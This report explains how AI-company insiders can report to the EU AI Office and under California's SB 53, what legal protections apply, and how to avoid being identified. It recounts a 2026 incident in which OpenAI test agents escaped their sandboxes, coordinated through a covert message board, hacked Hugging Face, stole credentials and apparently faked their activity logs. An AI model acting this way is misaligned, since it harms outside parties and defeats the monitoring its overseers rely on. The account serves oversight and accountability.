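# Whistleblower channels run by AI regulators: how developers' employees report, what protects them, and how supervisors act on tips

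## What these channels are and why supervisors need them

A regulator-run channel lets a company's staff report what they have seen to the public authority that supervises the company. The two main channels for AI developers' staff are in the EU and California. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do a wide range of tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini), and it runs a whistleblower tool. In California, the Attorney General and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) take reports under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted through the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and usually called SB 53.

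An employee who knows of a skipped safety test can report it within the company or to a journalist instead of to a regulator. An internal channel keeps the report inside the company and is often the fastest way to get a fault fixed, if the people who receive the report want to fix it. SB 53 requires the largest developers to offer an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports. A journalist can make the matter public but cannot force the company to hand over its records, and a worker who goes to the press usually has weaker legal protection than one who goes to an authority.

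Mandatory company reports are easy to confuse with tips because both go to the same authorities, but the developer writes the mandatory reports. It decides whether an event counts as a reportable incident and how to describe it. An employee's tip reaches the supervisor without the developer's screening.

### From exit agreements to SB 53

The demand for such channels grew out of a dispute at OpenAI in 2024. The company wanted departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise it, and those who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused with nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI backed down once the press covered the story, but the law had offered Kokotajlo very little protection.

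In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower law would not help because it protects people who report illegal acts. Most of what worried them was not illegal. They asked the companies, among other things, for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.

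In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required annual outside audits of leading AI companies, and asked three academics and policy experts to lead a study of what the state should do instead. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. They took no position on any bill, but found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and set out principles under the motto "trust but verify". One principle is that whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing are the key instruments of transparency. They argued that clear protections for whistleblowers could bring out information beyond what developers choose to disclose.

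Newsom signed SB 53 three months later. The California Legislature copied that principle almost word for word into the Act's findings but left out third-party evaluations. The omission is consistent with the rest of the statute, which, as Mission Local points out, does not require companies to hire outside auditors. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Without a compulsory audit, verification probably depends more on what insiders are willing to report.

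### The duties an insider might see broken

SB 53 also partly answered the 2024 letter by turning voluntary promises by developers into legal duties. The heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

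Such a company must write and publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its models. The framework must cover, among other things, the thresholds at which the company treats a model's capabilities as dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, and the security of the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine the model's behaviour). It must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight.

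The company must then comply with the framework it has written. For an insider, this is the most useful duty in the Act. No California statute requires a particular test before release, but a large developer that promises one in its framework and skips it has broken state law. However, a vague framework contains few commitments that a company could breach. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

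All frontier developers, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Act recognises four kinds of incident:

- access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, without authorisation, where death or bodily injury results;
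- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which in outline means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

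Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks they have assessed from internal use. The default interval is three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

A frontier developer also must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer must not make such a statement about its compliance with its framework either. Statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. A case can therefore depend on what people at the company knew when it made the statement, and the best evidence of that is usually in their messages to one another.

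The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, assess and reduce those risks, and protect the models against theft and attack. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with the measures they have taken. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be for this duty to apply.

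In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to a framework much like California's. A company that departs from the Code has not necessarily broken the Act, so a report is more useful if it also names the relevant duty in the Act.

### What stays inside the company

A supervisor checking any of these duties starts with documents the company wrote: the framework, the report that accompanies a new model, the risk summaries and any incidents it has reported. SB 53 lets developers redact the published versions to protect trade secrets and security. The evidence of whether a promised test took place, or who objected when it did not, is in chat threads and system logs that outsiders do not normally see.

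The best-documented example of that gap is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks reduced. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks without supervision, inside "sandboxes" that were supposed to have no internet access. They found flaws in an internal server that supplied software packages, reached the internet through that server, and also used it as a message board to share discoveries.

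Some of them then searched for the answers to the test. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. Over the next two days agents ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers, collected more credentials and obtained a limited amount of private data. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system and said the company had reported it to law enforcement, but Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff connected the alert to the intrusion the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) said publicly that its models were responsible.

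More than a month later, on 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that an internal team had observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a server outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. They had the server rebuilt and testing resumed, and the agents were back online by 8 July. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) adds that OpenAI agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for vulnerabilities as early as May.

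For about seven weeks before anyone outside the company suspected it, people at OpenAI had seen agents getting out of their sandboxes. One of them could have told a regulator, though it is hard to say how much good that would have done. Nothing public shows that anyone on the team thought of reporting it or understood how serious the signs were, and an official who read in May that a test agent had reached the internet might well have filed the message and moved on. Still, a report would have put the warning on record outside the company that missed it, which is a modest case for a channel.

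### How the regulators found out

The authorities learned much of what they know from public statements. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg OpenAI had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities. The spokesperson did not say which authorities or what the company had told them. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES official, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

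Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached much the same view in July, though less confidently. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm on a scale that nobody suffered here, which leaves deception. They thought it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI, but much harder to show that the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. KQED went further and reported that the Act expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. ExploitGym, as Arnold and Llerena observe, was meant to measure hacking.

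Some of the evidence of deception came out only after the hearing. On 26 August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its investigation with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Mission Local reports that, according to METR's findings, agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes it easier to argue that deception occurred, but it does not settle the point about catastrophic risk. The investigators agreed to look only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs in May, and not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

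The legal position is no clearer in Europe. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026) believes that OpenAI went beyond what the Act clearly required at least once, as discussed in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. For another incident, "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office was in touch with OpenAI but had received no formal report.

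By October the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, as Euronews first reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents.

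California's Attorney General issued OpenAI a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, and sued the company in November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI responded to the subpoena with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted communications. This is one party's account, and the case is still before the court. But the difficulty is common to investigators, who have to demand records without knowing which ones exist. An employee who has read the relevant messages can tell them what to ask for.

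## Reporting to the EU AI Office

The AI Act Whistleblower Tool is an online form with a private inbox. The AI Office opened it on 24 November 2025, and reports go straight to the Office rather than to a national authority, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026). At first, the Office could receive tips about general-purpose models but could not enforce the Act against their providers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). It first used those powers on 24 August, when it sent model providers what it called a "simple request for information", though Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the request as less simple than its title suggests.

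### Who can use the tool

The reporter needs a professional connection to the company. The Commission's questions and answers, as quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), list current and former employees, self-employed people who work with the provider, shareholders, and members of its administrative, management or supervisory bodies. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, also mentions contractors, and AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds suppliers. So a contractor who spent three months trying to break a model's safeguards should qualify, as should an employee who left last year. Job applicants are a less certain case because the Commission's list does not include them, although the Whistleblower Directive covers them, as Koivula and Koch note in their guide to it.

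The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) helps insiders at AI companies find legal advice. It also advised the Commission on the tool's policies, so it knows them well but is not a neutral judge of them.

People who work outside the EU can also use the tool. AIWI gives the example of an employee in California, who would get confidentiality from the Office but not the EU's protection against retaliation. That matters because most leading developers are headquartered in the United States, and many of the people who could report a skipped test or a hidden incident work there.

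### What falls within the Office's remit

The Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models. It also directly supervises some AI systems, meaning products built around a model. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, describes two main groups of these systems. The first is systems whose maker, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying model. ChatGPT is an example. The second is systems inside the very large platforms and search engines, such as Facebook, YouTube and Google Search, that the EU has designated under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms.

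Some systems stay with national authorities even when they would otherwise fit the first group. The Commission's list of exceptions includes AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, and AI in critical infrastructure. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* found that the amended Act has a longer list that also covers systems provided by law enforcement, border authorities and financial institutions. Anyone reporting on a product in one of those areas should check the Act itself.

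Latvijas Banka lists four kinds of breach, covering prohibited practices, transparency duties, the rules for high-risk systems and the duties of general-purpose model providers. A July 2026 amendment postponed the main high-risk rules until at least December 2027, so for now a report has a stronger legal basis if it concerns one of the other three.

The European Commission invites reports on more than breaches of the law. The tool's page asks for "harmful practices or other violations", and AIWI quotes the Commission as welcoming information on any activity that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. This helps someone who is worried but cannot say which article the company has broken. However, it does not give the Office power over dangerous but lawful conduct, which is what OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff complained about in their 2024 open letter.

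The Act's coverage is hardest to determine for testing before release. Model providers' duties apply to models placed on the EU market, and Constantin reports that some lawyers doubt the Act covers incidents during internal testing, citing its exemption for research. A reporter need not settle this question before filing, but should say whether the model was on the EU market at the time and, if not, whether the company planned to release it there.

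### Filling in the form and using the inbox

The form accepts reports in any official EU language and supporting documents in "any relevant format", according to the Commission, as quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). The Commission is more specific about useful evidence in *Whistleblower tool*, the page for its older tool for reporting breaches of the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms). The Commission welcomes reports, memos, email exchanges, data metrics, internal research and records of decisions, all of which would be just as useful in an AI case.

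Reporters do not need proof, but AIWI advises that they need reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. It adds that the Office can assess and respond to a concern even if no breach turns out to have occurred. The Office also advises on whether the tool is the right place for a concern, so a cautious person can ask a general question first and withhold the details until the Office answers. AIWI recommends talking to a lawyer before filing anything, and it can connect people with lawyers who work on such cases for free.

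After someone submits a report, the Office posts updates and follow-up questions in the secure inbox, where the reporter can reply anonymously. An official might ask which version of a document the report refers to, or which team keeps the test records. AI CERTs' *EU Whistleblower Tool Boosts AI Act Enforcement* describes the login details as pseudonymous, meaning they identify the case but not the person.

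Reporters who leave no address have to keep signing in to check for messages, because the Office has no other way to reach them. If they lose their login details, they will probably lose access to the conversation, and a question left unanswered for two months could end the case.

### What the Commission promises

The Commission says it uses certified encryption and restricts access to reports within the Office. According to AIWI's account of the confidentiality policy, three dedicated staff members receive all reports, and the Office needs the reporter's consent before it shares identifying information with third parties. AIWI says it cannot verify how these protections work in practice.

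The tool runs on Integrity Line, a commercial whistleblowing product made by EQS Group. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, reports that the tool's data is stored in Microsoft data centres in the EU and encrypted in transit and in storage. It also reports that civil society groups have asked for the full security audits, but it gives little support for these details.

Before submitting a report, a reporter should check the tool's privacy statement for how long the Office will keep it. PPC Land reports a ten-year retention period for the separate channel for downstream providers, but there is no good reason to assume that it applies here too.

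According to Pingen, the Office is to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and say within fourteen working days whether the case is within its competence. It should give feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. AIWI gives the first limit as seven days, without specifying working days.

The Commission appears to have adopted these time limits voluntarily. The Whistleblower Directive sets similar limits, but only for authorities that EU countries designate, and the Commission is not one of those. AIWI likewise says that the Office volunteered to follow the Directive's confidentiality standards, and that no other EU-level body had done so. A reporter who has heard nothing after six months would therefore struggle to enforce the deadline in court. They could complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration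 by EU institutions, but the Ombudsman can only make recommendations and does not accept anonymous complaints.

Even if the Office meets every deadline, the process is slow compared with the incidents it is meant to catch. Suppose someone at OpenAI had used the tool in late May 2026, when staff saw test agents reaching the internet. The Office would have had to say whether it could handle the case by mid-to-late June, before the July break-in at Hugging Face. Feedback would not have been due until around the end of August, after OpenAI had published its own account. The date of an imminent release or test therefore belongs in the first line of the report.

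The Commission appears to have published no figures on the tool's use, so it is hard to tell how well the tool works. AI CERTs found none as of early 2026, and none seem to have come out since. For comparison, AI CERTs cites 20 reports to the Digital Markets Act tool in 2024, the year that tool opened, and about 100 messages a year to the Commission's anonymous antitrust channel since 2017. If the AI Office's tool gets similar use, it probably receives dozens of reports a year at most.

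### The two routes that require a name

The Commission runs two other channels for complaints under the AI Act, and neither is anonymous. The AI Act Complaint Tool is open to any person or organisation, even without a professional connection. It covers only the AI systems that the Office supervises directly. The Commission expressly excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of general-purpose model providers. Complainants must give their name and contact details, state the country where the incident occurred, and describe the alleged breach in detail.

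Companies that build products on another company's model, which the AI Act calls downstream providers, have their own complaints channel under Article 89(2). In *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the European Commission asks them to fill in and sign a form, explain why they qualify, give reasons and enough information for the Commission to assess the claim, and send everything by email. The channel covers Articles 53 to 55. A company might use it if a model provider refuses to hand over technical information that the Act entitles the company to receive.

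PPC Land warns that the Commission keeps the personal data from such a complaint for ten years after closing the file, and that the accused company can get access to the file when it exercises its rights of defence. A small firm that complains about its model supplier therefore has to assume that the supplier will find out. An employee of that firm may prefer the anonymous tool, but it is unclear whether working for a model provider's customer counts as a professional connection to the provider.

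| Who is reporting, and about what | Where to send it | Name required? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with a professional connection to a model provider, about a breach of the AI Act | AI Act Whistleblower Tool | No |
| Anyone, about an AI system that the AI Office supervises directly, such as one inside YouTube | AI Act Complaint Tool | Yes |
| A company that builds on another company's model, about that model's provider | Downstream-provider channel | Yes, on a signed form |
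| Anyone, about any other AI system, such as a hiring tool whose maker did not develop the model | National authority | Depends on the country |
| An insider at a large platform, about a breach of the Digital Services Act or Digital Markets Act | The Commission's tool for that law | No |

An outside researcher with good evidence that a provider never evaluated its model cannot file a formal complaint through these routes. The researcher has no professional connection to the provider and builds nothing on the model, and the Complaint Tool does not cover the duty to evaluate models. The researcher can still write to the Office or publish the evidence.

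A national authority is the right recipient for reports about most ordinary uses of AI. If a recruitment company buys access to a model and builds a tool that screens job applicants, the authority in the relevant country supervises the tool. National authorities also supervise the systems that the Act leaves to them by exception. Other laws have their own supervisors, so a report that a company trained a model on medical records without permission belongs with a data protection authority, even if the training may also have breached the AI Act. For general-purpose models, McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* explains that the EU has centralised enforcement in the AI Office, so a developer's model does not fall under an Irish AI regulator just because the developer has an office in Ireland.

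### An engineer in Dublin

Suppose an engineer works in the Dublin office of a company that makes one of the most capable AI models. In its safety framework, the company promises that before each release it will test whether the new model can carry out serious cyberattacks. The engineer knows that the company released its latest model in the EU without running this test.

The engineer first needs to connect the broken promise to a duty in the AI Act. The most relevant is the Article 55 duty to evaluate models with systemic risk. The engineer would then allege that the company put the model on the EU market without evaluating a serious risk that its own framework had identified. The company's most likely answer is that it ran another test that covered the same risk. The report should therefore name any substitute test the engineer knows of and explain why it was not enough, or say that the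 engineer knows of none.

The Code of Practice adds a second argument if the company signed its safety and security chapter. Meta, for example, refused to sign the Code when it came out in July 2025. For a signatory, the skipped test is relevant to the commitments to carry out the framework and to analyse risks through model evaluations. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of the Code's Commitment 8, suggests two more points.

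Measure 8.1 of the Code requires a provider to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and to describe the allocation in its framework. An engineer reporting a skipped test can therefore look up which role should have made sure it took place, and cite that role instead of naming a colleague. Measure 8.2 requires the provider to give the people in those roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. If the evaluation team skipped the test because it never got the computing time, that is a separate failing, and a more serious one than forgetting the test, because it may have affected other tests as well.

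It is difficult to prove that a test was never run. The best single document would be a message in which someone decides to drop it. Failing that, an evaluation plan that includes the test and a results summary that omits it make a strong case together. A release checklist with the item unticked would also help, as would a task-tracker entry closed without results. If the company told the public or the Office that it had completed its planned evaluations, the engineer should quote the statement and its date, since a false statement may matter more than the missing test.

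The engineer does not have to attach all of this, or perhaps any of it. The Office can demand the documents itself once it knows what they are called and where the company keeps them. A description of the tracker entry may be almost as useful as a screenshot of it, and it is much less likely to identify the person who sent it. The text of the report could be as short as this:

> In its safety framework (version of 3 March 2026, section 4), the company promises to run a cyberattack evaluation before each release. It released this model in the EU on 9 October. Nobody ran the evaluation, and the sender knows of no other test of the same risk. The evaluation team's task tracker and the release checklist should both show this. Few people know that the evaluation wasn't run, so please ask for the records of every evaluation of this model without naming this one.

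### What can give the sender away

The last two sentences of that report are there because the Office's questions could reveal who sent the tip, which is the engineer's main problem and one that encryption cannot solve. If only three people know that the test never took place, and the Office asks the company about that test, the company has three suspects. It may focus on one of them if that person objected to the release in a meeting. A broad request for all the evaluation records would expose the same gap and reveal much less about the source. The Office has promised not to share identifying information without consent, but an official in Brussels cannot know that a harmless-looking detail points to one person in Dublin unless the reporter explains it.

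The engineer can also increase the number of people who could have made the report by relying on documents that a whole department can open instead of on a private conversation, and by leaving out how they learned of the gap. If the company is about to circulate a summary of the evaluations to a hundred people, it may be worth waiting a week, unless the delay would expose people to serious danger. Each of these precautions has a drawback, because an official can more easily set aside a vaguer report. The inbox helps because the engineer can begin with the general allegation and add details once the Office has shown how it intends to use them.

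Files can also identify the person reporting, though this risk is easier to avoid. A text document can carry its author's name and earlier versions of its wording, and a photograph may record the time, the place and the phone that took it. A screenshot can show a username, a time zone or open browser tabs. Retyping the relevant words into a new plain-text file removes the hidden data, but not any small differences in wording that the company may have introduced to tell copies apart. The company's logs may also show who opened or downloaded a document the day before the report was submitted, so it is safer for the engineer to describe a document they read months ago in the normal course of work than one they searched for just before reporting.

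The language of a report can also help identify the person who wrote it. The tool accepts Portuguese, but if the evaluation team has only one Portuguese speaker, English is safer. It also helps to leave out the reporter's favourite phrases and in-house nicknames for projects. It is sensible to write the report as if the company will read it one day, because a developer facing a fine has a right to see the evidence against it.

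The engineer should file from a personal device on a private connection, since an employer can often see which sites its staff visit on work computers and networks.

### When the breach is outside the remit

The Office cannot act on some reports, even if they are true and important. The engineer's case would be much weaker if the company had never placed the model on the EU market, or if the model fell below the Act's systemic-risk category. The Office should then tell the engineer within fourteen working days that it lacks the authority to handle the case. AIWI says the Office refers cases outside its scope to the appropriate channels in EU countries, and the consent rule should prevent it from passing on the engineer's name without asking.

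Other European institutions handle misdirected reports differently. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, sends information about its other tasks to the department concerned. If it finds a report irrelevant, it deletes the personal data when the retention period ends. A whistleblower who wants a misdirected report to reach the right people should therefore ask the AI Office where it will go, and be ready to file it again elsewhere.

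If the Dublin engineer's employer is a large frontier developer under SB 53, the engineer could instead report the broken promise in California, where it is sufficient grounds by itself.

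## What protects a reporter in the EU

The AI Office cannot reinstate an employee who reports to it and then loses their job. The employee has to sue the employer in a national court under a national whistleblower law. Three provisions connect that law to a report about the AI Act.

### From the AI Act to a national court

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of the people who report them (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*).

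The AI Act needed Article 87 because the Directive does not cover all EU law. Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) covers breaches in listed areas, such as product safety, financial services and data protection, and an annex lists the laws covered. A 2019 note by the Council of the European Union calls the annex exhaustive. When the EU passed the Digital Markets Act, it also amended the Directive. It did not do this for the AI Act, so people who report AI Act breaches are protected mainly by Article 87.

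The Directive binds the EU's member countries, and a worker cannot normally enforce it against a private employer. An employee in Paris, for example, relies instead on the French law that implements it. According to Koivula and Koch, every EU country had adopted such a law by July 2025, but the Commission had found in 2024 that several countries' laws fell short, including on protection against retaliation.

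The Directive defines a "competent authority" as a national one, which the AI Office is not. However, Article 6(4) protects people who report to EU institutions "under the same conditions as persons who report externally". The AI Office is part of the Commission, so a report through its tool should qualify.

Koivula and Koch nonetheless expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection, since these authorities could pass a case on to Brussels. They wrote this before the tool opened, and Article 6(4) protects reports to national authorities and to EU bodies equally. Their preference for national authorities still makes sense where national law is vague about reports to EU bodies.

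### Who qualifies

To be protected, reporters must have had reasonable grounds, at the time they reported, to believe that the information was true and fell within the Directive's scope. They can report inside the company first or go straight to an authority, and in some cases they can go public. Reporters who make an honest mistake keep their protection, but countries must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

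To meet the condition about scope, a reporter needs only a reasonable belief that the matter is covered. The AI Act may not cover internal testing because of its research exemption, and Koivula and Koch think it unclear whether someone who reports a risk arising only from a company's internal use of a model would qualify. But when even lawyers disagree, a court should be slow to call an engineer's belief unreasonable.

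The Directive also covers breaches that are "very likely to occur", attempts to conceal a breach, and conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. An engineer who learns that the company will release a model in the EU next month without evaluating it can therefore report before the release. None of these provisions protects someone who reports conduct that is dangerous but lawful.

Employees, freelancers, shareholders, trainees and the staff of contractors and suppliers can qualify for protection, as can people who have left the company or only applied for a job there. Protection against retaliation also covers colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work because of the report, companies that the reporter owns or works for, and "facilitators", who help with the report in a work-related context. Koivula and Koch point out that only individuals can be facilitators, so a colleague who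 helps draft the report is protected, but a support organisation is not.

Anonymous reporters keep their rights if the employer later identifies them and retaliates, provided they met the ordinary conditions. However, they may have to prove in court that the report was theirs, so it is worth keeping the tool's confirmation of receipt and the inbox login details somewhere other than a work device.

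Under Article 16, a national authority may reveal a reporter's identity without consent if the law requires it for an investigation or court case, including to protect the rights of the accused. The authority must normally warn the reporter first and explain its reasons in writing. The AI Office follows the same standards voluntarily, so its promise to ask for consent may have a similar exception.

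### Retaliation and the burden of proof

Article 19 bans any form of retaliation, including threats and attempts. Its examples include dismissal, demotion, a withheld promotion, a pay cut, a bad reference, ostracism and blacklisting across an industry. Ending a contractor's agreement early also counts, which matters to the many outside testers AI developers hire for a few months at a time.

The list also includes financial loss, so cancelling an employee's shares because they had reported a breach would probably be retaliation. OpenAI's exit agreements threatened people with that loss if they refused to sign. Article 24 adds that no agreement, company policy or condition of employment can waive these rights, including an agreement to take disputes to private arbitration. A non-disparagement agreement could still stop a former employee from criticising the company in general terms, but not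 from making a report that meets the Directive's conditions.

Retaliation is hard to prove because employers rarely write down that they are punishing someone for a report. Under Article 21(5), the employee has to establish only that they made a report and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove it had "duly justified grounds".

Suppose a company dismisses an engineer three weeks after the engineer files a report and blames a restructuring. To support that explanation, it would need evidence such as a plan that named the engineer's post before the report, or proof that it cut similar posts by the same criteria. A poor performance review written the week after the report would be much less convincing. The company might also argue that it didn't know who filed the report, and if the court accepts this, the engineer's case becomes much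 harder. Anonymity therefore makes retaliation less likely but may make it harder to prove.

EU countries must provide full compensation and, where appropriate, temporary relief during the case. The National Whistleblower Center, a US nonprofit, lists reinstatement, lost past and future income, legal expenses and medical costs among the possible remedies, though the details depend on national law. Temporary relief may be worth more than the final award, because a court case can outlast an employee's savings or a foreign employee's work visa.

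### Confidentiality agreements and copied documents

Under Article 21(2), a person who reports in accordance with the Directive does not break any restriction on disclosing information, including a non-disclosure agreement, if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. If the company sues for defamation, breach of copyright or disclosure of trade secrets, the reporter can rely on the report to have the case dismissed.

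The word "necessary" limits what a reporter can safely send. A reporter could easily justify sending a message in which a manager cancels a safety test, but would find it harder to justify sending the team's full chat history. A copy of the model's weights would almost never be necessary to show that nobody ran a test.

Under a separate rule, reporters are not liable for acquiring or accessing the information they report unless doing so was a crime in its own right. According to the National Whistleblower Center, this protects people who copy documents they can lawfully access or take them off the premises. Breaking into a colleague's account could well be a crime, and ordinary criminal law would then apply even if the report was correct.

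The Directive does not override the rules on classified information or on communications between lawyers and their clients. Journal officiel's *Loi n° 2022-401 du 21 mars 2022* (2022), the French law that carries out the Directive, has similar exclusions. An email from the company's lawyer warning that the release would break the AI Act may be the engineer's best evidence, but it is also among the most dangerous documents to attach to a report. The engineer can usually describe the missing test without it.

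### Going public

The Directive also protects people who take their information to the public, but on stricter terms. Under Article 15, they are protected if they first reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. They may report internally before going to the authority, but an internal report alone is not enough for this route. The authority's time limit is three months, or six in justified cases.

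A person can go public without reporting first if they reasonably believe the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. They can also bypass the authority if they reasonably fear retaliation for reporting to it, or if it is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence or because the authority is colluding with the company. A further exception applies in countries with their own rules protecting people who give information to the press.

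An employee who used the AI Office's tool on 1 September 2026 and has heard nothing of substance since has just passed the three-month limit. The time limits in Article 15 refer to national authorities, but Article 6(4) treats people who report to EU institutions in the same way, so the employee has a good argument that the limits apply. Relying on that argument would still be risky, because the Office could say that it needed six months, or that it had taken appropriate action it could not describe. Koivula and Koch add that countries have written this part of the Directive into their laws differently, often as a last resort.

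The exception for imminent danger is harder to apply to AI. It would probably apply if a developer were about to release a model that it knew could help people make a biological weapon. It may not apply if a developer skipped an evaluation, because nobody yet knows whether the model is dangerous, even though the evaluation is meant to find that out. No court appears to have decided the question.

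### Reports made before August 2026

The tool opened in November 2025, more than eight months before Article 87 applied. Under *Article 113* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), some parts of the AI Act start earlier or later, but Article 87 follows the general starting date, 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, amends nothing between Articles 77 and 95, and its changes to Article 113 do not affect the general date.

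Creatives Unite quotes the Commission's warning that people who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report an AI Act breach had no legal protection from their employer's retaliation. Pingen notes that confidentiality was the main safeguard in those months.

The Directive already covered reports of breaches of EU law on product safety, consumer protection, privacy and information security. Someone who reported that a company had trained a model on stolen medical records could therefore have relied on the data protection rules, but a report of a skipped test for biological weapons would have been much harder to fit into one of those areas.

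AIWI argues that the Directive covered the whole AI Act from the start, because the Act is a product safety law. Another argument is that the Directive covers "breaches relating to the internal market", and the EU adopted the AI Act to improve that market. But the Commission said the opposite, and Article 87 would have been largely unnecessary if either argument were right. Someone already in court could use these arguments, but they are a poor basis for deciding to report.

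National law could also give broader protection than the Directive. The French bill, as adopted by the Assemblée nationale, defines whistleblowing to include reports of breaches of EU law in general, without listing specific areas. An employee in Paris who reported an AI Act breach to the right French authority in January 2026 should therefore have had protection already. Protection for a report to the AI Office was less secure, because the French rule on reports to EU institutions refers to matters within the Directive's scope.

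Whether the law protects someone who reported in January and lost their job in October is unsettled. The employer acted after the ban on retaliation took effect, and Article 87 has no exception for older reports. But protection under Article 6 depends on what the reporter had reason to believe at the time of reporting, and in January the Commission was telling people that the Directive did not yet cover such reports. If the breach is continuing, or the company is still concealing it, an early reporter can reduce the uncertainty by sending the AI Office an updated report now.

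### Whether national laws have caught up

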